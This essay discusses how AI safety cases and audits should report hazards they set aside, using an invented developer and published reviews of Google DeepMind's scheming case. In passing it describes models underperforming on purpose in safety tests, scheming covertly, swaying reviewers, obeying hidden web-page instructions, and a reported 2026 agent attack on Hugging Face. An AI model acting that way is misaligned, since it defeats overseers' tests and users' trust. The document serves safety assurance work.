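# Reporting dismissed hazards in AI safety cases and audit reports

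## What happens to a dismissed hazard in a safety case or audit

A safety case is a written argument that uses evidence to show why a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the British nuclear industry adopted the method in 1965, in response to the Windscale fire of 1957, and that offshore oil and the railways followed after disasters of their own. Under this approach, the regulator sets a safety goal and the operator must show how it meets that goal. AI developers have begun to adopt the method. *Safety cases at AISI* (2024), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), noted that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both included safety cases in their plans for more capable models.

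A hazard is a condition or behaviour of a system that could lead to harm. Safety case writers are likely to start with more hazards than the finished document discusses. They analyse some at length and set the others aside. Someone who reads only the verdict ("the risk is very low", say) cannot tell which hazards the writers set aside, or why. People disagree about whether developers and auditors owe their readers that information, and in how much detail.

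### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The scope specifies the system and the conditions under which the argument holds. The objectives define "safe enough". In the paper's illustrative sketch, the system must have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The evidence consists of test results, expert opinion and reports from red teams, which attack the system to find its weaknesses. The argument links the evidence to the objectives through a hierarchy of smaller claims, and it starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe.

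Safety cases sometimes omit the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published framework that places evidence directly beneath the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". If the evidence is a hacking test that the model failed, someone still has to explain why it would also fail against a real bank, and that explanation can leave out hazards. For example, if the test gave the model no human accomplice, the result covers only attacks that the model carries out alone.

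An audit report is an outside reviewer's written judgement on a developer's system, safety case or safety practices. The reviewer judges whether the developer has made the case for safety, but does not have to make that case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes one such review, which took about four person-months. The safety case claims that Google DeepMind's model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The reviewers used a method called Assurance 2.0 and, among other checks, wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a system is not safe enough.

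Auditors also leave out some of the concerns they consider. This team brainstormed routes to severe harm and developed four of them, and it chose its three counter-cases from a longer list. An appendix lists several points that the reviewers noticed on first reading but never developed, including the assumption that a model's ability to scheme is all or nothing.

### Twelve hazards, nine of them dismissed

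In this invented example, a developer called Larkfield plans to release a model that can browse the web and act for its users. Its staff identify 12 hazards, analyse 3 in the safety case and dismiss the other 9.

| No. | Hazard (invented) | What Larkfield did with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps a novice make a biological weapon | Analysed |
| 2 | Carries out a cyberattack on infrastructure | Analysed |
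| 3 | Sabotages Larkfield's own safety research | Analysed |
| 4 | Users become emotionally dependent on it | Out of scope |
| 5 | A thief steals the model and runs it without safeguards | Out of scope |
| 6 | Helps someone build a radiological device | Screened out as negligible |
| 7 | Many users' agents trade alike and disrupt a market | Screened out as negligible |
| 8 | Talks an employee into handing over passwords | Screened out as negligible |
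| 9 | Deletes a customer's data by mistake | Closed: safeguard |
| 10 | Reveals personal data from its training material | Closed: safeguard |
| 11 | Obeys instructions hidden in a web page | Closed: safeguard |
| 12 | Underperforms on purpose in safety tests | Raised as a defeater, then refuted |

Larkfield's staff think of hazard 11 in a workshop. Much of the industry appears to identify hazards this way. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies a structured method from systems engineering, found that developers' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussion and forecasting but describe no systematic way of identifying hazards. Larkfield's staff then enter hazard 11 in the hazard log, the running record of every hazard identified, with its status and the reason for that status.

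The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022) describes what happens next. Staff work out the sequence of events that leads from the hazard to an accident, evaluate the risk, choose a safeguard and name an owner for it. In Larkfield's sequence, a user asks the agent to compare insurance quotes, one page carries an invisible instruction, and the agent sends the user's documents to a stranger. The safeguard is an approval step that requires the agent to ask the user before it sends anything. The entry stays open until someone confirms that the safeguard works. Larkfield's testers stage 1,000 attacks, and the approval step stops 990 of them. The ten successful attacks point to a residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards and analysis. Someone must accept or refuse that risk, and Larkfield's head of product accepts it. The log's administrator closes the entry and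 attaches the test results.

The safety case then omits the dismissed hazard, discussing only hazards 1 to 3, and concludes that the risk of severe harm is very low. Two months later, Larkfield lets the agent post on websites without asking for approval. The approval step no longer covers every way documents can leave, so the reason for closing the hazard's entry no longer holds. Readers of the safety case can't notice this because it never mentions the hazard.

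Under the ministry's procedure, staff must never delete such an entry. They close it, mark it "out of scope" or "not considered credible" if either label applies, and give the justification. Readers can then tell a hazard that somebody dismissed from one that nobody thought of, which they cannot do when a document discusses only three hazards. Barrett and colleagues had this problem with Google DeepMind's paper, which describes three threats (sabotage of code, of research and of decisions) without a hazard log or an argument that the list is complete. They could not tell whether a fuller analysis existed inside the company.

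### What a reader needs to check a dismissal

Larkfield dismissed its nine hazards on four different kinds of ground, and a reader who wants to check them needs different information for each.

When a developer rules a hazard out of scope, the reader needs to know which system, setting, harms and time period are in scope. This was hard to find in the Gemini case. The headline claim covers all severe harm, but the text mostly concerns scheming. The paper does not define severe harm, so Barrett and colleagues supplied their own threshold (losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident). They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant Google DeepMind alone or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. The reader also needs to know who is now responsible for the hazard. When a hazard belongs to another project, the UK Ministry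 of Defence has staff pass it to the person responsible there and record that they did so. Without that step, both projects' documents can omit the hazard. Google DeepMind's safety framework treats misuse and misalignment as separate categories, and the reviewers point out that a human misusing a misaligned model fits neither.

Screening means removing hazards from detailed analysis by a stated rule, such as a probability below a threshold. The reader needs the rule, the estimate for each hazard and the number of hazards screened out, because small risks add up. If a developer screens out *n* hazards, each with a probability below *t*, their combined probability can approach *n* × *t*. Suppose Larkfield takes the one-in-ten-million objective from Buhl and colleagues' sketch and screens out any hazard it estimates at below one in a hundred million. Hazards 6, 7 and 8 could then account for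 almost a third of the allowed probability without detailed analysis, and ten such hazards could account for nearly all of it. So could a single hazard if its estimate were ten times too low. There may also be no number to check. Most analysis in safety cases for frontier AI is qualitative, according to Feakins and colleagues, so "negligible" will often be a judgement, and the reader needs to know who made it and on what basis.

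A safeguard can close a hazard only while the safeguard works. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, lists what each log entry for an intolerable hazard should contain, including the preventive control, the test that verifies it, a link to the evidence, an owner and a trigger for checking again. The paper also separates hazards whose control depends on the trained model's own behaviour from hazards that an independent mechanism controls. Retraining the model can invalidate the evidence for the first kind. The second kind needs checking again when the mechanism or its operating conditions change. Larkfield's approval step is an independent mechanism, and the new permission to post on websites changed its operating conditions. A log entry reading "hazard 11: closed, approval step in place" would not have alerted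 anyone, but a stated trigger such as "retest if the agent gains a new way to send data" would have.

Hazard 12 threatens the safety argument itself. It is a defeater, which is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning in a safety case. If the model underperforms on purpose in safety tests, the results behind hazards 1 to 3 mean very little. Larkfield addresses this doubt by training a copy of the model intensively on the test tasks. It sees hardly any improvement and concludes that the model was not holding back. To check that conclusion, a reader needs the strongest version of the doubt, an account of how thoroughly anyone investigated it, and Larkfield's reply. More generally, AISI says a search that finds no danger deserves trust only if there is a positive argument that the search was reliable, for example that the red team was capable and had good incentives.

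A safety case can leave some doubts unresolved. Google DeepMind listed several defeaters to its own case and called them important, but maintained that the case would hold for the near future. Barrett and colleagues object that it neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why that risk was acceptable. In their view, when a defeater stays open in a safety-critical case, someone has to assess, communicate and accept the residual doubt.

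Publishing a premise at least lets outsiders challenge it. The Gemini case rests partly on the premise that a misaligned model would need the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm. The reviewers could find this premise only because Google DeepMind had published it. They countered with the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines without any concealment. The example weakens the premise, which ruled out a whole class of accidents, but it does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

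### How much to report, and to whom

A developer or auditor can report dismissed hazards at four levels of detail. The table shows what each would mean for hazard 11.

| Level of reporting | What Larkfield would print (invented) | What a reader could check |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | "The risk of severe harm is very low." | Nothing beyond the author's reputation |
| Verdict with main reasons | The same, plus the findings on hazards 1 to 3 | The reasoning on those three hazards |
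| List of dismissed hazards | "Hidden instructions in web pages: closed." | Whether Larkfield thought of the hazard at all |
| List with the reason and evidence for each | "Closed. The user must approve anything the agent sends. The step stopped 990 of 1,000 test attacks. Retest if the agent gains a new way to send data." | Whether the dismissal was sound, and whether it still is |

The right level of detail may depend on the reader. An internal decision-maker, such as a chief executive or a board, must accept or refuse the residual risk, usually in limited time. A regulator must decide whether the developer has met its obligations. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) calls for a concise summary for the person who approves the report, and considerably more technical detail for the regulator, with references to the underlying documents. The safety case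 report is a summary of the safety case, but its template includes any counter-evidence that might invalidate the case, and the hazard log sheets as an appendix.

Outside reviewers have the most use for the full log, because their job is to find what the developer missed or dismissed too easily. The UK Ministry of Defence requires projects to give safety auditors access to their logs. Barrett and colleagues had no such access. They worked from published documents, with one clarification of the main claim beforehand and comments from Google DeepMind on a draft near the end, so they had little more information than any member of the public.

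The public is the hardest audience to define because it includes customers, journalists, rival developers and people looking for a weakness to exploit. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes giving this audience a hazard log in AI system cards, the documents that describe a system and its safety measures. The log would list each hazard's probability and describe its safeguards. AI developers also now publish risk reports, which vary in how much they disclose.

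How much detail to report and who gets to read it are separate decisions, so Larkfield could send its regulator all nine entries with evidence and print a single sentence on its website. People disagree about which combination should be normal. One position is that a safety case or audit report should list every dismissed hazard and the reason for dismissing it. Another is that the report should give only the verdict and its main reasons, because a long list of dismissed hazards takes effort to write and read and may mislead. The third is that reviewers and regulators should see everything while the public gets a summary.

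## The view that every dismissed hazard should be listed with its reason

The most reasonable version of this view requires little for each hazard. Larkfield would print an entry for each of the nine hazards it dismissed, giving the reason, the evidence for it and the change that would reopen the question. It would not have to analyse the radiological device as fully as the biological weapon. Most of this text should already be in the hazard log. The view covers only hazards that someone examined, so nobody has to address every danger a critic can imagine.

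The closest support in the safety case literature concerns defeaters (reasons to doubt a safety argument) rather than hazards, but dismissing either takes the same kind of judgement. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) says engineers should search a safety case for defeaters as energetically as they search a system for hazards.

### What Assurance 2.0 does with refuted defeaters

The reviewers of the Gemini case used Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby designed partly to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes. Safety case writers are especially prone to this bias because their job is to build a case for the system. Outside reviewers can correct them, but they usually review the case only occasionally, and mostly near the end. Under Assurance 2.0, the writers therefore look for defeaters from the start. Some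 defeaters show that the evidence is too weak for the claim, for example because the tests used an earlier version of the software. Others are evidence that the claim is false.

The authors can stop when the case is "indefeasible", meaning they have dealt with every doubt they identified and are confident that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. A case can meet this standard with some doubts unresolved, as long as someone has examined and consciously accepted them.

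Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, explain the procedure. Anyone reviewing the case can attach a doubt to any part of the argument, even one as vague as "there's something missing here". The software then treats that part, and every claim that depends on it, as unsupported, so nobody can call the case complete. If investigation shows the doubt is justified, the case's authors must change the argument or the system, or accept a residual risk if it is small enough. If the doubt is a false alarm, they write a short argument refuting it and the case regains its support. At Larkfield, hazard 12 (the model underperforms on purpose) would leave the test results on hazards 1 to 3 unsupported until the training experiment restored their support.

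The three main papers on Assurance 2.0 differ on whether a refuted defeater must stay in the document. In 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby wanted authors to document defeaters and their defeat as "essential parts of the case", much like a hazard log. They made an exception for simple errors of reasoning, which the method's standard forms of argument are meant to prevent. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), they still told developers to record defeaters and how they resolved them, but the stated purpose was to avoid repeated work and "optionally to aid reviewers". In the 2024 paper, a refuted defeater "can be retained" as commentary to help later developers and evaluators who have the same doubt. Keeping refuted defeaters is therefore optional, although the case must record any decision to accept a doubt that remains.

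The case for making the second part compulsory is fairly strong, because keeping refuted defeaters takes little effort once someone has written them down. Adelard, the firm behind the software, advertises functions that hide resolved defeaters from the diagram and export defeaters as a table. Deleting them also removes information about how hard anyone looked for problems. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a measure of confidence written *x*|*y*, where *x* is the number of defeaters resolved and *y* the number raised. If Larkfield raised twelve and resolved eleven, it would report 11|12. If it deleted the resolved ones, it would report 0|1, the same as a company that had raised a single doubt and failed to resolve it. The measure is crude, since it does not define how much confidence each resolved defeater should add, and eleven trivial doubts count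 as much as eleven serious ones.

Few safety case authors seem to keep such records. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that engineers often deal with defeaters implicitly while questioning their own arguments. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to a safety case about cyber misuse, cites a study in which at most two of 19 practitioners named the method as a way of gaining confidence.

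### Defeater Cards

In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard form for these records. They gathered 46 papers, mainly on safety cases, with some on AI auditing and software design. Two of them coded the papers independently, and the team turned the results into 16 criteria for documenting a defeater. One criterion covers the reason for "identifying, prioritizing, or dismissing" it. Others cover the residual risk, the events that should prompt another look, and the challenges and replies that led to the decision.

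The card itself has seven parts. Here is how Larkfield might fill one in for hazard 12.

| Part of the card | What it records | Larkfield's entry (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Identifier, type, version, date, status | LK-12, evidence, version 2, refuted |
| What? | The claim affected, the doubt and its source | The test results for hazards 1 to 3 may be too low because the model held back. Raised in a workshop. |
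| Why? | Rationale, assumptions, severity | High severity. The dismissal assumes that intensive training would bring out a hidden ability. |
| Who? | The people or tools involved and their expertise | Two evaluation engineers, no outside reviewer |
| When? | Trigger, frequency, stage of the system's life | Before each release |
| Where? | The component and conditions concerned | The safety test suite |
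| How? | The response, its reliability, its limits and the residual risk | Trained a copy on the test tasks and scores rose by one point. A model able to resist the training would pass this check. |

A reader of this card can object that the dismissal depends on an assumption about training that nobody outside Larkfield has checked. If the card had said only "we found no evidence of deliberate underperformance", the reader would not have learned about the assumption or that it was unchecked.

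Gohar and colleagues argue that rejected arguments can be as informative as accepted ones, because they give auditors evidence that the finished safety case cannot. They also think it is especially important to give a reason when dismissing a defeater. These claims are reasonable, but the paper does not test them on readers and leaves user studies to future work. It demonstrates the cards on a drone and on a molecular program built from DNA. The drone card shows the benefit of writing down assumptions. The safety case had treated several sensors as backups for one another, but poor calibration can make the combined system amplify their shared errors. However, neither card shows a dismissal, because the drone defeater is still open and the DNA one has a mitigation. The paper's examples for the status field are "open", "mitigated" and "residual", none of which describes a doubt that proved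 unfounded. Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that full documentation takes considerable time and that developers could still omit or misclassify defeaters to make a case look robust.

### A published table with open and closed entries

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer example, a trial safety case for a fictional company called RobotCorp. The company wants an AI coding agent, built on Gemini 2.5, to write software for robots that work beside people. The case claims that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months, where unacceptable harm includes any death and any loss above $10 million.

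The main table lists 18 defeaters, one superseded and 17 open or unresolved. A second table gives the status of ten doubts about RobotCorp's oversight of the agent and contains most of the closed entries. The first four rows below come from the main table and the last three from the second, all with simplified wording.

| Reason to doubt the case | Status | Comment in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight that works on human employees may not work on an AI | Superseded | Stricter controls replaced this assumption |
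| The agent may act faster than anyone can respond | Unresolved | High severity |
| Nobody derived the 1 in 10,000 target | Open | Moderate severity |
| Using the agent may change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways | Open | High severity, and more evidence would not settle it |
| The agent's descriptions of its own changes may sway reviewers | Cancelled | The case no longer assumes that a human reviewer can beat the agent |
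| The agent may hide its abilities in tests, so RobotCorp prepares for too weak a threat | Deliberately untreated | Detection reads the agent's code and does not rely on the test results |
| A defect that reviewers miss may injure someone | Discharged | The robot's physical controls would also have to fail |

The closed entries are worth reading because they reveal two problems that a reader with only the open entries would have missed. The last closed entry depends entirely on the physical controls, and the safety case makes three claims about those controls without listing any evidence. The entry about swaying reviewers is also less settled than "cancelled" suggests. Elsewhere in the same case, the authors raise nearly the same doubt and leave it unresolved when they warn that the wording of a proposed code change can steer reviewers' attention even if reviewers do not see the agent's explanation.

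The study tries out a method, and its authors call the case a work in progress, so these gaps do not reflect badly on it. They also caution that an open defeater marks a place where the case needs more evidence or argument, and does not by itself mean the case will fail.

### A dismissal may itself be wrong

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. To find the overall probability, the reader has to add the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed:

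P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(argument sound) + P(harm | argument flawed) × P(argument flawed)

The vertical bar means "given that". In the paper's example, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of harm is 1 in 1,000. The first term of the sum is just under one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

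A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all journals faced the same scrutiny as the leading ones, and a paper can be seriously wrong without being retracted. Mistakes also happen when the stakes are high. The designers of the bomb for the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but their model neglected reactions involving lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, and the fallout led to the death of a Japanese fisherman.

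The paper's main test case is the safety of particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists considered whether it could produce "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert the Earth into more of the same. A key analysis put the probability below two in a billion per year of operation. That analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the estimated probability.

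The argument had a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions have not destroyed the Earth or the stars we see. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noted that observers always find their own planet intact, however dangerous such collisions are, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the physicists had been right to dismiss the hazard, although their reason was incomplete. Outsiders could repair the argument because the physicists had published it.

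For the later Large Hadron Collider, a 2008 analysis of black holes used three arguments in sequence. Several physical theories imply that a black hole made by the collider would decay almost at once. If it did not decay, it would probably keep its electric charge. It would have to lose that charge to be dangerous, given that black holes made by cosmic rays are harmless. If both arguments failed, either the black hole would grow too slowly to matter within the Earth's natural lifetime, or similar ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each argument covers part of the risk that the previous one is flawed.

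They still thought that the safety report did not settle the question. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running the collider. With 6.5 billion people then alive, the chance of destroying the Earth would have to stay below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the report's argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15%, and they saw no basis for assuming that it was. They stress that these figures are illustrative.

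The physicists never published a probability for the black hole disaster, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of them mentioned odds below 1 in 10⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. That number is nearly useless on its own, because the chance of an error in the reasoning behind it is much larger than 1 in 10⁴⁰. The three published arguments are far more useful to a sceptical reader.

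If a reported risk is as low as one in a billion, a flaw in the argument for it is more likely to mean that the true risk is higher than reported, because almost any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument may also be flawed. Even if it had a 90% chance of being wrong, and the one in a billion figure were correct in that case, the combined estimate would still be about one in ten million.

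The correction matters much less when the reported probability is higher, unless the argument is weak. The figures in the second and third rows are invented.

| Reported probability | Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of harm if it is flawed | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
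| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | About 11 in 10,000 |

A reader cannot choose between the last two rows without seeing the reason for the dismissal. Suppose Larkfield put hazard 8, in which the model talks an employee into handing over passwords, at 1 in 10,000 a year because the model failed to persuade any of 200 employees in a trial. The true success rate could still be as high as 1.5% at the 95% confidence level, so the trial alone does not justify calling the hazard negligible. A reader with basic statistics could work this out only if the report listed the result, "0 of 200", rather than just "screened out as negligible".

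### Small risks add up

Because small risks add up, nine hazards that Larkfield dismissed at 1 in 10,000 a year each could have as much as a 9 in 10,000 chance of producing at least one occurrence in a year. The chance cannot be higher than that, however the hazards are related. If they are independent, it is slightly lower. If all nine share a cause and always occur together, it is 1 in 10,000.

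Staff can accidentally hide a large risk when they divide up hazards. A single entry for "the agent leaks data" at 9 in 10,000 would deserve full analysis, but nine entries for nine kinds of data at 1 in 10,000 each might all be screened out. A reader who has the list of dismissed hazards can recombine the nine entries.

The RobotCorp case shows how easily a developer can use up its whole allowance. It divides the 1 in 10,000 into 1 in 20,000 for harm through human malice, 1 in 40,000 for mistakes by the agent and 1 in 40,000 for scheming. These add up to the full 1 in 10,000, leaving nothing for a hazard outside the three categories. The case then assigns the full 1 in 40,000 for scheming to harm through the robots' software, leaving none for harm a scheming agent causes through the company's own systems. It notes that the allocations at this point are not yet set. Readers can spot the gap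 because the case prints the figures.

Doubts about the argument add up in a similar way. Bloomfield and Rushby say that adding the doubts in a claim's supporting claims gives a sound, though often very conservative, upper limit on the doubt in the claim itself. Suppose each of Larkfield's dismissals has a 1% chance of being unsound, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is unsound is about 9% with nine dismissals, and would be about 60% with 90. The verdict "the risk is very low" reads the same in both cases, so even the number of dismissed hazards is worth reporting.

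However, "below 1 in 10,000" might mean one in a billion, in which case the nine hazards add almost nothing to the total risk. To know, readers need each hazard's estimate as well as its name.

### Estimating the hazards that nobody found

The overlap between two independently compiled lists of hazards can give a rough idea of how many hazards are missing from both, provided each list includes the dismissed ones. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, then catch a second batch and count how many are marked.

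Suppose an outside team examines Larkfield's model without seeing the company's hazard log. Larkfield has 12 hazards, the outside team finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The outside team therefore found half of the hazards that Larkfield knew about. If it also found half of all the hazards that exist, then its 10 hazards are half the total, and the total is 20:

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

The two lists together contain 16 different hazards (12 + 10 − 6), which suggests that about four remain undiscovered.

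This calculation requires Larkfield's dismissed hazards. If the outside team had only the published safety case, it could compare its list with just three hazards, and it would probably have found all three because they are the most obvious. The estimate would be 3 × 10 / 3 = 10 hazards in total, which is fewer than Larkfield had already written down.

The method assumes that both teams examine the same system with the same scope and that neither list influences the other, so the outside team has to finish before it reads the log. Someone must also decide when two differently worded entries describe the same hazard, and with lists this short, a single decision can change the estimate considerably. An overlap of 5 would give an estimate of 24 hazards with 7 undiscovered, while an overlap of 7 would give about 17 with 2 undiscovered.

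The assumption most likely to fail is that hazards are equally easy to find. Some are hard for everyone to find, perhaps because no similar system has ever caused that kind of harm. If there were ten more hazards that neither team could have thought of, the lists would still contain 12 and 10 entries with 6 in common, and the estimate would still be 20, although the true number would be 30.

Hazards that are merely difficult to find also pull the estimate down. Say there are 20 easy hazards, which each team has a 1 in 2 chance of finding, and 20 difficult ones, which each team has a 1 in 10 chance of finding. On average, each team will list 12 hazards, and about 5 will appear on both lists. The formula then gives roughly 28 when the true number is 40. Teams with similar training and blind spots are likely to produce this kind of underestimate. Teams that deliberately look in different places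 can produce an overestimate, because their lists overlap less.

For these reasons, the result is better for warning that hazards are missing than for estimating how many. If two competent teams produce lists that hardly overlap, neither list is close to complete. A large overlap is weaker evidence that the lists are complete, because both teams may have found only the hazards that are easy to find. The estimate also doesn't measure how serious the missing hazards are.

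### Knowing when a reason has expired

The new permission to post on websites invalidated Larkfield's reason for closing hazard 11, and a more capable model can also invalidate a reason. Suppose Larkfield's previous model persuaded none of the 200 employees to hand over a password, but its next model persuades 12. An entry for hazard 8 that reads "0 of 200 employees persuaded, repeat the trial for each new model" would show that the dismissal no longer holds.

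Gohar and colleagues include such triggers in their criteria and add that a written record helps when the people who made the decision have left. The RobotCorp case applies triggers to its main claim, which holds for a particular model version, the software around it and its permissions. If any of these changes, the agent may still propose code, but it cannot add code to the product until RobotCorp repeats its checks.

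Dismissals that depend on a model's inability to do something are likely to become invalid first. Barrett and colleagues cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and displayed stealth and situational awareness. They expect that developers of the most capable systems will soon be unable to argue that their models cannot scheme. Developers would then need to reconsider every hazard they had dismissed for that reason, and they could find those hazards quickly only if they had recorded the reason.

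A developer could do all of this with a private log. The argument for sharing the reasons is that a dismissal can also stop being valid when the system is used in a new setting, and the developer may not know that it has. Google DeepMind's claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on assumptions about oversight inside the company, and a customer such as RobotCorp gets the model without that oversight. RobotCorp may also care about losses far below $1 billion. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend that AI developers tell their customers the conditions under which a safety claim holds, as suppliers of railway and car components already do. RobotCorp can then check whether its factory meets those conditions, which Google DeepMind cannot do.

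## The view that a report should give only the verdict and its main reasons

On this view, Larkfield's report should state the verdict and explain only the findings on hazards 1 to 3. The nine dismissed hazards would stay in the hazard log.

### What the Nimrod Review asked for

The best-known support for short reports is *The Nimrod Review* (2009), which the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave wrote for the UK government after a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft's safety case was bulky but missed the danger. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) restates the dozen faults he had found in military safety cases. One was excessive length, which he blamed partly on consultants who wanted to justify their invoices and give their reports a "thud factor". Another was giving minor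 hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones.

Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases" so that authors would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. He also said they should be "succinct", "home-grown", "accessible", "proportionate", "easy to understand" and "document-lite". "Home-grown" means that the military should write the case itself, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. That December, he noted that the ministry had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, now gives its inspectors an appendix on the shortcomings he identified.

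However, Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the longer record. He wanted one concise risk case for each type of aircraft, "backed up by a single Risk Register". In the 2017 speech, he compared a good safety case to the Pompidou Centre in Paris, which has its pipes and ducts on the outside. His recommendations support a short document with a full record behind it, but they leave open how much of that record outsiders should see.

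Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, said in a passage quoted by Haddon-Cave that a safety case need not set out how the operator examined, assessed and controlled each risk. He thought it should be enough to point to the methods used and to where readers can find the details.

A report can leave the details to the hazard log only if readers can open the log and it supports the report's claim. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, lists this among the traps for safety case authors. They write that they have acceptably mitigated all identified hazards and refer the reader to the hazard log, when the real argument is less straightforward.

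### Length can hide the hazards that matter

Suppose a board member has 30 minutes for Larkfield's report and divides the time equally among the hazards it covers. She can spend 10 minutes on the biological weapon if the report covers 3 hazards, but only 2.5 minutes if it covers 12.

Authors can also lose sight of the main argument. *Safety Case Development* warns that the volume of low-level analysis for a large system can obscure the high-level argument. According to the Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation*, offshore safety cases are now 400 to 800 pages long, and very few of the workers they are supposed to protect will ever read one. Even Gohar and colleagues, who want fuller records of defeaters, accept that putting all the detail into the safety case itself quickly makes it unwieldy, and they keep that detail on separate cards.

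The best reply is that authors can solve most of this with layout. Larkfield could put the three main hazards first and the nine dismissed ones on a single page at the back, with the most serious at the top. The Hazards Forum itself says that one line of justification should be enough for a risk so low that it needs no further reduction, and nine such lines would already make a list of dismissed hazards with reasons.

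The Nimrod case is also weaker evidence against length than it first appears. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes Haddon-Cave's finding that the aircraft would not have been lost if the safety case had been prepared with proper skill, care and attention. A two-page summary of the same poor analysis would also have left out the danger.

This objection therefore applies mainly to lists that give every hazard equal prominence, but it gets stronger as the list grows. At 45 lines to a page, 900 dismissed hazards would fill 20 pages even at one line each, and few board members would read them.

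### A long list can look complete

Larkfield's list of 12 hazards has no entry for the agent spending a user's money without permission, an obvious danger for a model that acts on the web. But a reader who sees emotional dependence, radiological devices and market disruption on the list may conclude that Larkfield considered everything.

Haddon-Cave warned of a "false comfort in complexity" when he discussed the diagrams, some of them yards long, that safety engineers use to lay out their arguments. Kelly similarly argued that nobody can judge an argument by counting the boxes in its diagram. The length of a hazard list is also a poor measure, because a team can add entries without finding anything new. Larkfield, for example, could split "reveals personal data" into separate entries for names, addresses and medical records.

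No list is proof of its own completeness, so this objection applies to every list, even a well-made one. Authors can reduce the problem by arguing separately that they searched well. *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (Graydon, 2016) describes a method by Hawkins and colleagues that requires such an argument. For each step of a safety case, authors must argue that the step has credible support, that they have identified the gaps in that support, and that the remaining gaps are acceptable. When describing the gaps, Larkfield might admit that it held only one workshop, with no outsiders present, and never systematically went through the actions its agent can take. Readers would then be less likely to assume that the 12 hazards on the list are the only ones.

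A short report can mislead in the same way. Someone who reads about three hazards may assume there are only three, or that the company checked everything else. With the full list, a reader can at least notice that it leaves out spending money, and ask about it.

### Authors can pad the list with weak hazards

Gohar and colleagues use the term "defeater hacking" for strategically omitting, misclassifying or selectively including defeaters to make a safety case look robust. They also warn about "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which make readers more confident without seriously testing the case. For example, an author who wants to impress a regulator can raise weak doubts and refute them all.

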